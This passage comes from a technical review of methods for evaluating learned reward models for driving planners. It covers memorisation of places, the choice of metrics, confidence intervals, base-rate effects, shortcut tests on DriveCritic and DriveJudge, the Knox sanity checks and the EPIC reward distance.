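Ego-MLP uses no sensor data and can't recognise a place, so its drop reflects other differences between the two training sets. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere, which is strong evidence that the planner memorised places. DrivoR is the most relevant case because it picks its path with a learned scorer. But the study measured how well the chosen paths performed, so it doesn't show how much a reward's agreement with experts would fall on new streets.

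Poh and colleagues also discuss a contrary result from Löwens, Funke and Condurache, who left Pittsburgh out of DrivoR's training data and found no drop on a benchmark that includes artificially rendered views. When Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out for DiffusionDrive and LTF and tested on ordinary recordings, both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Memory may therefore help less when the images look different from the originals. The problem extends beyond NAVSIM, as *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) had already found overlapping locations in nuScenes and proposed a split by region.

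Both main tests against human judgements may have this problem. Song and colleagues took their training pairs from NAVSIM's training scenes and their test pairs from its test scenes, so most of the test pairs probably show streets from the training set. *DriveJudge* cuts several two-second windows from each stretch of driving and doesn't say whether all the windows from one stretch went into the same set.

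### Choosing the measure in advance

A researcher who calculates many measures and then picks one can nearly always find an improvement. If 42 independent comparisons involve no real difference, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴², or 88%.

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared driving planners before and after optimisation. To limit false positives from running many tests, they grouped the tests into fixed families and applied the Holm correction to each. In one family of 42 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/42, or about 0.0012, the next below 0.05/41, and so on. They counted every test in a family, even when a published table shows only some of them, because leaving out failed tests would make the rest easier to pass.

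Researchers also need to decide in advance how to treat ties, which are common with rule-based scores. With 800 candidate paths per scene, Zhu and colleagues found that several paths tied for the highest PDMS in 274 of 450 difficult scenes. Counting a tie as half right is fair because a score that never separates the two paths then gets 50% accuracy, rather than the 100% it would get if ties counted as right.

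### Four measures from one table

In this invented example, an expert rates three paths in each of two scenes on a scale of 0 to 10 and decides whether each path is acceptable. A reward model scores the same paths.

| Scene | Path | Expert's rating | Acceptable | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | Pass wide | 9 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Van | Wait | 7 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Van | Squeeze past | 3 | No | 0.70 |
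| Red light | Stop gently | 10 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Red light | Brake late and hard | 6 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Red light | Drive through | 1 | No | 0.20 |

*Pairwise accuracy* is the fraction of pairs of paths from the same scene that the reward orders correctly. The two scenes have three pairs each, and the reward orders five of the six correctly, for an accuracy of 83%. It wrongly scores squeezing past above waiting.

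*AUC* compares every acceptable path with every unacceptable one, including those from other scenes. Four acceptable paths and two unacceptable ones make eight comparisons. All four acceptable paths score above driving through the red light, but only the wide pass scores above the squeeze. The AUC is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. Two of the three errors are comparisons between the squeeze and stopping at the light, which may not be meaningful if the reward was trained only to rank paths within a scene. Calculating the AUC separately for each scene gives 50% for the van and 100% for the light, an average of 75%.

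*Average precision* describes how useful the reward is for finding failures. Someone reviewing the paths from the lowest reward to the highest would find the first failure, driving through the light, in first place and the second, the squeeze, in fifth. Precision is the share of the paths reviewed so far that are failures. It is 1/1 at the first failure and 2/5 at the second, so the average precision is

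$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{5}\right) = 0.70$$

With a large number of paths, a random order has an average precision close to the overall share of failures.

*Rank correlation* uses the expert's full ranking. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of paths and d is the difference between a path's rank by the expert and its rank by the reward. For the van, the ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, which gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The order at the light is perfect, so the average is 0.75. Ranking all six paths together gives only 0.43, again because the reward scores stopping at the light below the squeeze.

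| Measure | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 83% | How often does the reward agree with the expert about two paths in one scene? |
| AUC | 62.5% | How often does an acceptable path score above an unacceptable one from any scene? |
| Average precision for failures | 0.70 | How many of the lowest-scoring paths are really failures? |
| Rank correlation within scenes | 0.75 | How close is the reward's full order to the expert's? |

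A planner choosing among paths in one scene needs a reward model with high pairwise accuracy or rank correlation, while a developer searching recorded drives for bad ones needs a high AUC or average precision. Results also depend on whether the model scores examples one at a time or compares them in pairs. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, reports that its model's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.42 with single scoring and 0.55 with pairwise comparison.

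Average precision also gives more weight than AUC to improvements near the top of the reviewer's list. Suppose a developer gradually lowers the reward for the squeeze until it falls below the reward for waiting, then the gentle stop, and finally the hard braking. Each step moves the squeeze closer to the top of the list and raises the AUC by 0.125, while average precision rises by 0.05, then 0.08, then 0.17.

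McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that this pattern is general. They also rejected the common claim that average precision is the better measure whenever one class is rare. Average precision suits a team that can review only the worst-looking clips, while AUC is better for comparing models when their use is not yet known.

### DriveCritic and the human-path baseline

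DriveCritic, the evaluator from Song and colleagues, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It chooses between two paths without scoring either, so pairwise accuracy is the natural way to test it. It receives images from three cameras, an overhead map for each path, the car's speed and acceleration, and each path's scores for lane keeping and progress.

The researchers first trained the model on 1,100 pairs with explanations written by GPT-5, which raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 64.5%. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct choices, which raised accuracy to 76.0%. An earlier version of the reinforcement learning stage, used without the first stage, reached only 46.4%.

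For n independent pairs and an accuracy of p, the standard error and 95% interval are

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

With 1,166 test pairs and p = 0.76, the standard error is 0.0125, and the interval runs from about 73.5% to 78.5%.

| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval, if pairs are independent |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 38.6–44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, the untuned base model | 48.0% | 45.1–50.9% |
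| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% | 50.4–56.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% | 52.3–58.1% |
| Supervised classifier | 64.8% | 62.1–67.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 73.5–78.5% |
| Always choosing the human's path | 78.2% | 75.8–80.6% |

The last row comes from the annotator's labels rather than the paper's results. The labels favour the human's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs.

Calling DriveCritic worse than a trivial rule would be unfair, because the model receives no label for the human's path and the researchers randomised the order of the paths. DriveCritic could also choose between two paths from a planner, which the rule couldn't do. However, in pairs that differ only in progress, the human's path is always the slower one, so a model that receives the progress scores could identify it. The 76.0% accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the model judges driving well.

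The comparison with the other methods is more informative because all of them were tested on the same pairs. The supervised classifier was also trained on *DriveCritic* data and received images, maps and rule scores, yet DriveCritic beat it by 11.2 points. This is good evidence that fine-tuning a VLM worked better than training that classifier. GPT-5 and o3 were not trained on these pairs, and both date from 2025, so their results are little evidence of how current VLMs would perform.

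EPDMS did worse than chance because the researchers looked for scenes where its rules might be wrong. Choosing whichever path EPDMS ranked lower would have scored about 58.6%, higher than GPT-5's score. In ordinary driving, EPDMS rankings would probably match people's preferences far more often.

### Intervals for related examples

The intervals above are too narrow if several pairs come from the same drive. A model that misjudges a narrow street once will often misjudge it again a few seconds later, so the second pair adds little information. If each drive supplies m pairs and the correlation between their results is r, the standard error grows by a factor of

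$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)r}$$

With four pairs per drive and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.38, and DriveCritic's interval would run from about 72.6% to 79.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes language model tests in which accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large.

To account for correlation within drives, Poh and colleagues resampled whole drives at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result each time. The interval spans the middle 95% of those results. The method needs no estimate of the within-drive correlation, and it works for AUC and rank correlation as well as accuracy.

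When two methods judge the same pairs, Miller recommends calculating the uncertainty of the difference directly. Only the pairs where exactly one method is right affect the difference. DriveCritic was right in about 886 pairs, and a baseline that always chooses the human's path would be right in 912. If DriveCritic was right in half of the 254 pairs where the annotator preferred the other path, it would be right in 127 pairs where the baseline is wrong, and wrong in 153 where the baseline is right. The baseline would then lead by 2.2 points, with an interval from 5.0 points in the baseline's favour to 0.6 points in DriveCritic's. The data would be too weak to show which agrees more often with the annotator.

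### DriveJudge and the base-rate trap

DriveJudge uses a VLM to decide which of seven rule-based checks make sense in a scene. Ordinary code then runs the selected checks and combines them roughly as EPDMS does. Unlike DriveCritic, DriveJudge gives each path a numerical score, so it can be tested with AUC as well as pairwise accuracy.

At the van, the VLM could remove the unfair penalty on the wide pass by dropping the checks for lane keeping and driving direction, which would raise its score from 0.44 to 1. If it dropped them for the squeeze too, that path would also score 1, because none of the checks measures the sideways gap and choosing among them can't add that measurement.

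*DriveJudge* tests this method on 1,083 windows of human driving, of which annotators called 76.7% reasonable. A method predicts that driving is reasonable if its score is above a threshold, and the table gives accuracy at two thresholds.

| Method | AUC | Average precision for failures | Accuracy, threshold 0.7 | Accuracy, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything reasonable | 50.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
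| EPDMS | 57.7% | 26.3% | 66.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% | 26.3% | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 23.7% | 76.7% | 72.5% |
| Supervised classifier | 58.4% | 33.3% | 77.0% | 33.5% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.9% | 59.0% | 80.9% | 84.0% |

GPT-5.4's scores didn't separate good driving from bad. Its AUC was 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. If the windows were independent, the interval around that AUC would be roughly 45% to 53%. Its accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 66.9% for EPDMS, but calling every window reasonable also scores 76.7%. GPT-5.4 mostly gave high scores, which raises accuracy on a test where most of the driving is reasonable.

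Researchers should fix the threshold in advance because accuracy can depend heavily on it. The supervised classifier's accuracy falls from 77.0% to 33.5% when the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9, even though its scores don't change. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold because it uses only the order of the scores.

DriveJudge's AUC of 78.9% is much higher than EPDMS's 57.7%. A smaller version of DriveJudge reached 78.0%, while a fine-tuned VLM that gave its score directly, without the rules, reached 68.7%. The rules therefore seem to help when a VLM selects them well. At its better threshold, DriveJudge is only 7.3 points more accurate than a baseline that labels everything reasonable.

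### DriveJudge on preference pairs

DriveJudge was also more accurate on the 862 *DriveCritic* pairs that remained after its researchers removed those they considered ambiguous:

| Method | Correct pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 487 | 56.5% |
| Distance from the human's path | 608 | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | 658 | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 714 | 82.8% |

The paper also lists GPT-5 at 55.20% and the supervised classifier at 64.80%. Both figures match those for the original 1,166 pairs, and neither corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 862. They were probably carried over from the unfiltered test, so they shouldn't be compared with the filtered results.

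DriveJudge's lead of 6.5 points over DriveCritic is too large to be chance alone. The interval for the lead is about 2.7 to 10.3 points, even when the two results are treated as coming from different pairs, which usually widens it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, though, because the researchers applied the same filter to the training pairs, removing 967.

The human-path baseline chooses whichever path is closer to the human's. DriveJudge chose correctly in 106 more pairs than this baseline, so it must have correctly chosen the path farther from the human's at least 106 times. Its result therefore can't come entirely from recognising human driving.

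However, a preference for progress could explain the difference, since the faster path is apparently the right answer in all 199 remaining progress-only pairs. If DriveJudge got all of those right, it was right in 515 of the other 663, or 78%. Always choosing the human's path scores 91.7% on those 663 pairs. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether DriveJudge is good at the harder choice between staying in the lane and moving out.

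### When failures are rare

DriveJudge selected for difficult driving, so about a quarter of its test windows are failures. Failures are much rarer on ordinary roads, so at the same error rates, a larger share of warnings there would be false alarms.

Suppose a detector recognises 90% of failures and also clears 90% of acceptable clips. If one clip in 1,000 is a failure, the chance that a warning is right is

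$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} = 0.009$$

If 1,000 of a million road clips are failures, a detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable clips would find 900 failures and wrongly flag 99,900 acceptable clips. About 99% of its warnings would be false alarms. On a test set where 23.3% of clips are failures, 73% of the same detector's warnings would be correct. For even half of its warnings to be correct on the road, it would have to leave 99.91% of acceptable clips unflagged while still catching 90% of failures.

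AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for medical image analysis, gives an example with a rare condition where the AUC is 0.95 but the average precision is only 0.32.

*VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo et al., 2026) measured the effect with real crashes. Its models detect crashes from accelerometers in commercial vehicles, without using the cameras. The best model's average precision was 97.5% on the main test set, where about 16% of events are crashes. The researchers then collected 735,000 harsh driving events from about 123,000 vehicles over two days. Only 143 were confirmed crashes, and the average precision fell to about 86%.

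A simple baseline that scores each event by its strongest horizontal acceleration did well on the main test set, with an average precision of 89.6%. But in the larger collection, when set to catch 108 of the 143 crashes, it also raised 780 false alarms, so only 12% of its warnings were correct. The best model caught the same number of crashes with 10 false alarms. Two models trained on 1% of the data had higher average precision than the baseline on the main test set but lower average precision in the larger collection. A test set with too many failures can therefore rank methods in the wrong order.

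The figures for the larger collection may still be too favourable. Bianconcini and colleagues checked only the 1,000 events that their models scored highest, so a crash that every model missed wouldn't be among the 143.

Such results are easier to interpret when developers report false alarms per hour. If a reward model scores 900 consecutive four-second clips an hour, a 10% false-alarm rate means about 90 false alarms an hour. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when control passes between a driver and an automated system, reports the share of events each model catches at a fixed number of false alarms per hour. In one task, the better of two models caught 7.3% of events at one false alarm an hour and 11.5% at two.

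### Breaking the result down by scene

Song and colleagues report only a combined accuracy of 76.0% for DriveCritic, which could come from very different performance on the two kinds of pairs. The model could score 91.7% on pairs where lane keeping and progress conflict and 55.3% on pairs that differ only in progress, which would make it little better than chance at judging progress. It could also score 72.9% on the first group and 80.1% on the second.

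The correlation between a driving measure and task success can change sign between types of scene. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) compares common driving measures with a score for completing a task while obeying a traffic sign. Across nine planners, efficiency had a rank correlation of −0.75 with that score overall, −0.70 for speed signs and +0.49 for signs about which way to go. But six of the nine planners scored zero on the last type, so the positive correlation depends on only three nonzero scores.

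Breaking accuracy down by category often leaves too few pairs in some categories to measure it precisely. *Event2Reward* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, reports its preference model's accuracy for each task. For one task, accuracy was 70%, with an interval from 20% to 100%. That task had only ten pairs, made by comparing each of two successful attempts with each of five failures, so one badly judged success could affect half of the pairs.

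For another task, the model got all eight pairs right, and the reported interval runs from 100% to 100%, which can't reflect the real uncertainty. If the eight pairs were independent, an exact calculation would put the lower end at 63%. The standard formula also gives an interval of zero width, because p(1 − p) is zero when the accuracy p is 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on such formulas with fewer than a few hundred examples. It favours Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of plausible accuracies and update it with the data.

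A developer can estimate how many labeled pairs are needed before collecting them. Measuring an accuracy near 75% to within 5 points requires about 290 independent pairs for each type of scene. Six types would need about 1,700 pairs, more than the *DriveCritic* test set contains.

The choice of measure can also favour some types of scene over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, in which 5% and 1% of examples were positive, and repeatedly selected whichever change most improved a single overall measure. Selecting by AUC improved both groups, while selecting by average precision mainly helped the group with more positives and, in one version of the experiment, made the other group worse. If failures were five times as common at roundabouts as on motorways, a team that chose its reward model by overall average precision could end up detecting failures better at roundabouts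 but worse on motorways.

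## Checking what the reward responds to

A reward model's scores can match experts' judgments because the model has learned to evaluate driving, or because it has learned a cue that usually accompanies good driving in the test data. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut*. A model that relies on a shortcut becomes unreliable when the cue is no longer correlated with driving quality.

The model may use speed as a shortcut. If it has learned to prefer slow driving, it would give a low score to a quick, wide pass of the van on an empty road. Another shortcut is any sign that a person drove the path. Human paths fit the car's current speed and have small irregularities, while the alternatives often come from a fixed list. The model can also use the look of the images, for example when only the crashes are simulated.

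Training can't separate two cues that always occur together. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred path leaves a wider gap and is also slower. Let the reward be w₁ for a wide gap plus w₂ for going slowly. The preferred path then leads by w₁ + w₂, so very different weights can fit the data equally well. They disagree only on a new pair in which the path with the wider gap is the faster one:

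| w₁ (gap) | w₂ (slowness) | Lead of the better path in training | Lead of the wider, faster path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

All three rows have the same training loss. If the developer also penalises the sum of squared weights, training selects the middle row, which gives the two new paths equal reward.

### Accurate rewards that produced bad behaviour

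The standard demonstration of this problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), uses simulated robots. Tien, He and colleagues chose three tasks with known true rewards: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They generated good and bad attempts by adding random actions to an expert program, and used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs made from 60 new attempts. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

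| Task | Pairwise accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the worse behaviour a higher score. The robot trained on that reward scored 45.0 under it, while the robot that did the task properly scored only 3.4. Poor training of the robots therefore doesn't explain the failures.

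In the feeding task, nearly all the training attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction rather than keeping it close to the mouth. Both rules raise the score as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, but the learned one gives an even higher score to a spoon behind the person's head. A driving reward could have the same flaw if every training path passed the van on the same side and the better paths were further from it.

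Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speeds of the arm's joints, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, because the reward model's shortcut there used the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needs. Hiding relevant information also hurt performance. In a separate feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model couldn't observe the food. The robot spilled the food on the way and brought an empty spoon to the mouth. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the task was still possible.

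Higher validation accuracy didn't reliably improve behaviour either. With noisy preference labels, some reward models that reached 99.5% led to worse behaviour than models that reached 98.5% with less training data.

These results show that a learned reward can have 97% pairwise accuracy and still be useless to optimise. They don't show how common the problem is in driving, because the networks were small and received measurements instead of images, and the labels came from a formula.

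In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) deliberately built misleading cues into six small grid worlds. In one, the goal is nearly always in the same place during training but can be elsewhere in the test. In others, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. The water is calm when the agent stops at the goal, but also when it stops anywhere else.

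Their method chooses the most informative attempts for a person to compare and places them in a full ranking. In a task with a lava hazard, it scored an average of 17.7 points over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Ordinary preference learning scored 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because only some runs learned the shortcut. One model can therefore pass a test that another model trained on the same data would fail. However, every method did badly in a task where the correct door was usually in the upper wall.

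### Five tests for shortcuts

A test for a shortcut changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed:

| Change | Result that counts against the model |
|---|---|
| Hide the images, or use images from another scene | Accuracy barely falls |
| Keep the images and change only the path | The score stays the same as the gap beside the van shrinks |
| Keep the drive and change only the weather or rendering | A worse path moves above a better one |
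| Swap the order of two candidate paths | The model chooses a different path |
| Reverse the usual link between a cue and the label | Accuracy falls sharply, possibly below 50% |

Blacking out the images gives a model an input it never received in training, so its accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Swapping in images from another scene reduces this problem because they still look normal. A cleaner test is to train a second model without images. If the full model is right 80% of the time and the image-free one 77%, the images add only three percentage points. A large drop in accuracy without the images shows that they matter, but the model could still be using them to recognise a street it has memorised.

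The path test is the most direct one for the van. A tester could move the path sideways in 10 cm steps, narrowing the gap from 1 m to 10 cm, and plot the score. The tester can use the same test to check whether the model responds to signs of human driving. If the score drops sharply when the human's path is replaced with a stored path only a few centimetres away, the model is probably responding to the path's source.

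When the weather changes, the order in which a reward model ranks the paths matters more than their scores. Rain can justify a lower score for the same speed, but it shouldn't make a close pass rank above a wide one. A simulator can test this by repeating exactly the same drive in sunshine and in rain. A test of rendering should also keep the drive the same and change only the rendering. In the comparison of real and rendered clips for RELACS, the rendered car had also left its route, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of rendering.

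Testing a reward model on pairs that reverse a correlation in its training data shows how heavily the model depends on that correlation. Suppose the slower path is better in 90% of the training pairs. A model that always chooses the slower path will be right 90% of the time on test pairs with the same split, 50% of the time on a balanced set, and 10% of the time on a set where the slower path is better in 10% of the pairs. A model that judges the driving should have about the same accuracy on all three sets if the pairs are equally difficult.

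### What the DriveCritic tests rule out

DriveCritic compares two paths in one prompt, so its answer could depend on which comes first. Song and colleagues swapped the order in every test pair and counted how often each model chose the same path. The last column follows from their figures because a model that changes its choice is right in exactly one of the two orders.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped order | Same choice in both orders | Right in both orders |
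|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 64.8% | 61.3% | 55.8% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, untuned | 48.0% | 48.7% | 74.9% | 36% |
| The same model after learning from explanations | 64.5% | 64.9% | 78.0% | 54% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.5% | 81.8% | 67% |

When the order of the options in each pair was reversed, DriveCritic's accuracy hardly changed, but its choice changed in 18.2% of the pairs. It chose correctly in both orders for only about 67% of them. Some of the changes may be random, since the model's answers vary slightly from one run to the next. Asking the same question twice in the same order would show how many.

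A developer could run the model on each pair in both orders and set aside the pairs with conflicting answers. DriveCritic would then be right on 82% of the remaining pairs but leave nearly a fifth of all pairs unanswered. Consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because the untuned model made the same choice in both orders three quarters of the time but was right less than half the time. A reward model that scores each path separately will always pass this consistency test if it gives the same path the same score every time.

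Song and colleagues also designed the dataset to block one shortcut. They had noticed that people usually preferred the human's path when it left the lane to keep moving. A model trained only on such pairs could learn to choose whichever path fails the lane-keeping check. They therefore added *mirror pairs*, in which the human stayed in the lane and the alternative left it:

| | Human's path | Alternative |
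|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Leaves the lane, progress of at least 0.88 | Stays in the lane, progress lower by at least 0.2 |
| Mirror pair | Stays in the lane, progress of at most 0.75 | Leaves the lane, progress higher by at least 0.2 |

In both types of pair, the human's path is usually the preferred one, and the path that leaves the lane is the faster one. Always choosing the path that leaves the lane now fails on the mirror pairs, and so does always choosing the faster path.

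But the mirror pairs don't prevent a model from choosing the human's path. They may even reward it, because every training label for these two types of pair marks the human's path as better. The progress limits also sometimes reveal which path is the human's. If the path that leaves the lane has progress of 0.80, the pair must be a mirror pair, since a human who left the lane would have at least 0.88. If the path that stays in the lane has progress of 0.78, the human must have left the lane. DriveCritic receives the progress and lane-keeping scores for both paths, so it could learn these rules without using the camera images.

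It is unknown whether it did. The natural test is DriveCritic's accuracy on the 254 pairs in which the annotator preferred the alternative, because a model that recognises human driving would get those wrong. Song and colleagues don't report that figure, and DriveCritic could have reached its overall accuracy even with all 254 wrong. Another test would be to change a progress score from 0.89 to 0.87 and nothing else. That difference is irrelevant to the driving, so a change in the answer would suggest that the model had learned the limits.

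The main *DriveJudge* test avoids this problem because people drove all of its clips. A reward model therefore can't separate reasonable clips from unreasonable ones by recognising a human driver.

### How much comes from the camera

A planner can do well on some driving tests without using images, even if it fails when it has to control the car. AD-MLP, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a small network that plans from the car's own past motion. It did well on nuScenes because the usual test there measures distance from the recorded path, and a car going straight at a steady speed usually keeps doing so. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, Chen and colleagues list its success rate as 0%, compared with 16.4% for the best camera-based planner in the same table that didn't use their rewards.

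Because DriveCritic and DriveJudge also receive an overhead map, they could estimate the distance to the van from the map alone. The camera would matter most for things the map leaves out, such as the van's hazard lights. Song and colleagues tried several ways of presenting the paths and scores, but they don't report a version without camera images.

*DriveJudge* includes a more detailed ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the system and tested how well each version separated reasonable from unreasonable driving. The simple classifier uses a fixed image network instead of a full VLM.

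| What judges the driving | Fine-tuned | Geometric rules | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM | No | No | 50.1% |
| VLM | No | Yes | 56.1% |
| Simple classifier | Yes | No | 58.4% |
| Simple classifier | Yes | Yes | 55.1% |
| VLM | Yes | No | 68.7% |
| VLM | Yes | Yes | 78.0% |

The rules raised the fine-tuned VLM's AUC by 9.3 points. They use the exact positions of lanes and other vehicles, so this gain came from better geometry, not from the camera. The VLM that scored 68.7% without rules also received the overhead map, so that isn't a camera-only result either. In a separate test without fine-tuning, removing the map from the VLM's input lowered the AUC from 56.1% to 52.4%, though the rules still had access to the positions. The paper doesn't include the more useful comparison, which would remove the camera and keep the map.

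DriveJudge's VLM may also have learned to judge the driving itself rather than to select rules. When a driver scored badly on a rule, the researchers labeled that rule irrelevant for training if the annotators had called the driving reasonable, and relevant if they had called it unreasonable. For these rules, predicting relevance is therefore the same as predicting the annotators' verdict.

The VLM could do this by judging the driving directly, since the car's path is drawn on its images. Changing only the path would help test for this. If a van blocks the lane and makes the lane-keeping rule irrelevant, the rule should be irrelevant whether the car passes the van widely or squeezes past it. If the VLM drops the rule for one path and applies it to the other, it is judging the manoeuvre. The scores might still be accurate, but the list of selected rules would be a misleading explanation of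 them.

DriveReward is better suited to testing the camera's contribution because it has no map. However, Chen and colleagues report no baseline without images, so it is hard to tell how much of its accuracy depends on the camera's view of the road. At high speed, a stored path that turns sharply is likely to leave the road, and the model could learn that from the speed and the path's coordinates alone.

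A model that gave the same answer for every path might predict collisions fairly well. Two untuned models with 2 billion parameters each matched the collision labels only 29.6% and 30.3% of the time, possibly because both predicted a collision for nearly every path. If so, and if nearly all the labels are a clear yes or no, always predicting no collision would be right for about 70% of paths. That is close to the fine-tuned baseline's 72.2% and about 10 points below DriveReward's 80.6%. The frequency of each label would show how accurate a constant answer is.

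In tests by Poh and colleagues, the camera-based planner DrivoR did far better than Ego-MLP, which receives no images. This suggests that images can matter a great deal for planning. But even if a planner needs images to find a good path, a separate reward model may not use them to judge one.

### Knox and colleagues' sanity checks

The tests described so far need a labelled dataset or a way to edit the inputs. Knox and colleagues proposed eight simpler checks, some of which need only a few imagined drives. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning.

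| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of the outcome? | Points for staying near the lane centre |
| Does it order drives as people clearly would? | A crash scores above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate the right amount of risk? | A large chance of crashing is worth a little progress |
| Does it contain a loophole? | A car collects progress points by driving in circles |
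| Is something missing? | Passenger comfort has no effect |
| Does it count something twice? | Collision and repair costs both include damage to the car |
| Did designers tune it by trial and error? | They adjusted the weights until one trained car looked good |
| Is the description complete? | The length of a time step is missing |

Knox and colleagues applied these checks to hand-written rewards. In 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed, the rewards clearly favored certain ways of driving, and all eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest that the checks could also be used to partially evaluate learned rewards.

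Their comparison between a crash and a parked car is easy to adapt to DriveReward, which predicts each of the five PDMS checks and combines them with the usual formula. The calculations below assume that both paths stay on the road and are comfortable, and that the crashing path receives the maximum progress score.

| Path | DriveReward's prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | No danger, no progress | 7/12 = 0.58 |
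| Crash | Detects the collision | 0 |
| Crash | Misses the collision but predicts a short time to collision | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Crash | Misses both | 1.00 |

Unlike a hand-written reward, which either passes this check or fails it, DriveReward can pass in one scene and fail in the next, depending on what it detects. Chen and colleagues don't separate missed crashes from false alarms, so we can't tell from their results how often it fails. A tester could measure this by comparing the score of each of several hundred paths that crash with the score for standing still in the same scene.

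The check on risk reveals a flaw that better predictions wouldn't fix. It looks for the probability of success p at which a gamble is worth exactly as much as a safe choice:

$$G(\text{stand still}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Under PDMS, standing still scores 7/12, a perfect pass scores 1 and a crash scores 0, so passing has the higher expected score when the chance of a perfect pass is above 7/12, or about 58%. A planner that maximises average PDMS would therefore pull out around the van even with a 40% chance of a crash. It would take the same risk if it maximised the output of a reward model that predicted PDMS perfectly.

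The hand-written rewards that Knox and colleagues examined also did badly. For each of the nine rewards they could test, the researchers calculated how far a car would have to travel per crash for the reward to favour driving over staying parked. Even the strictest would favour driving if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

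Checking a reward model on individual drives can miss its errors on others. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two whole reward functions without training a policy on either.

Two rewards can favour the same driving even when their numbers are very different, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't work as a comparison. The rewards may differ only in scale, or only by *potential shaping*, which adds points for reaching a situation and takes them away for leaving it.

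EPIC first removes the shaping by transforming each reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. S and S′ are situations drawn independently from the data, A is a random action, and 𝔼 is the average over them. If shaping adds a point for reaching s′, it also deducts a point from every step that leaves s′. The first term in the brackets includes those steps, so the two changes cancel.

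The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a set of steps and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.2. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that the distance doesn't depend on the rewards' scale, on a constant added to them or on shaping.

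The difficulty for learned rewards is that S and S′ are independent. EPIC may ask for the reward of a step that begins behind the van and ends a tenth of a second later on a motorway. A learned reward has never encountered such a step, so its answer is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, addressed this with a distance called DARD. It uses a model of how things move to choose next situations that are possible, or nearly so:

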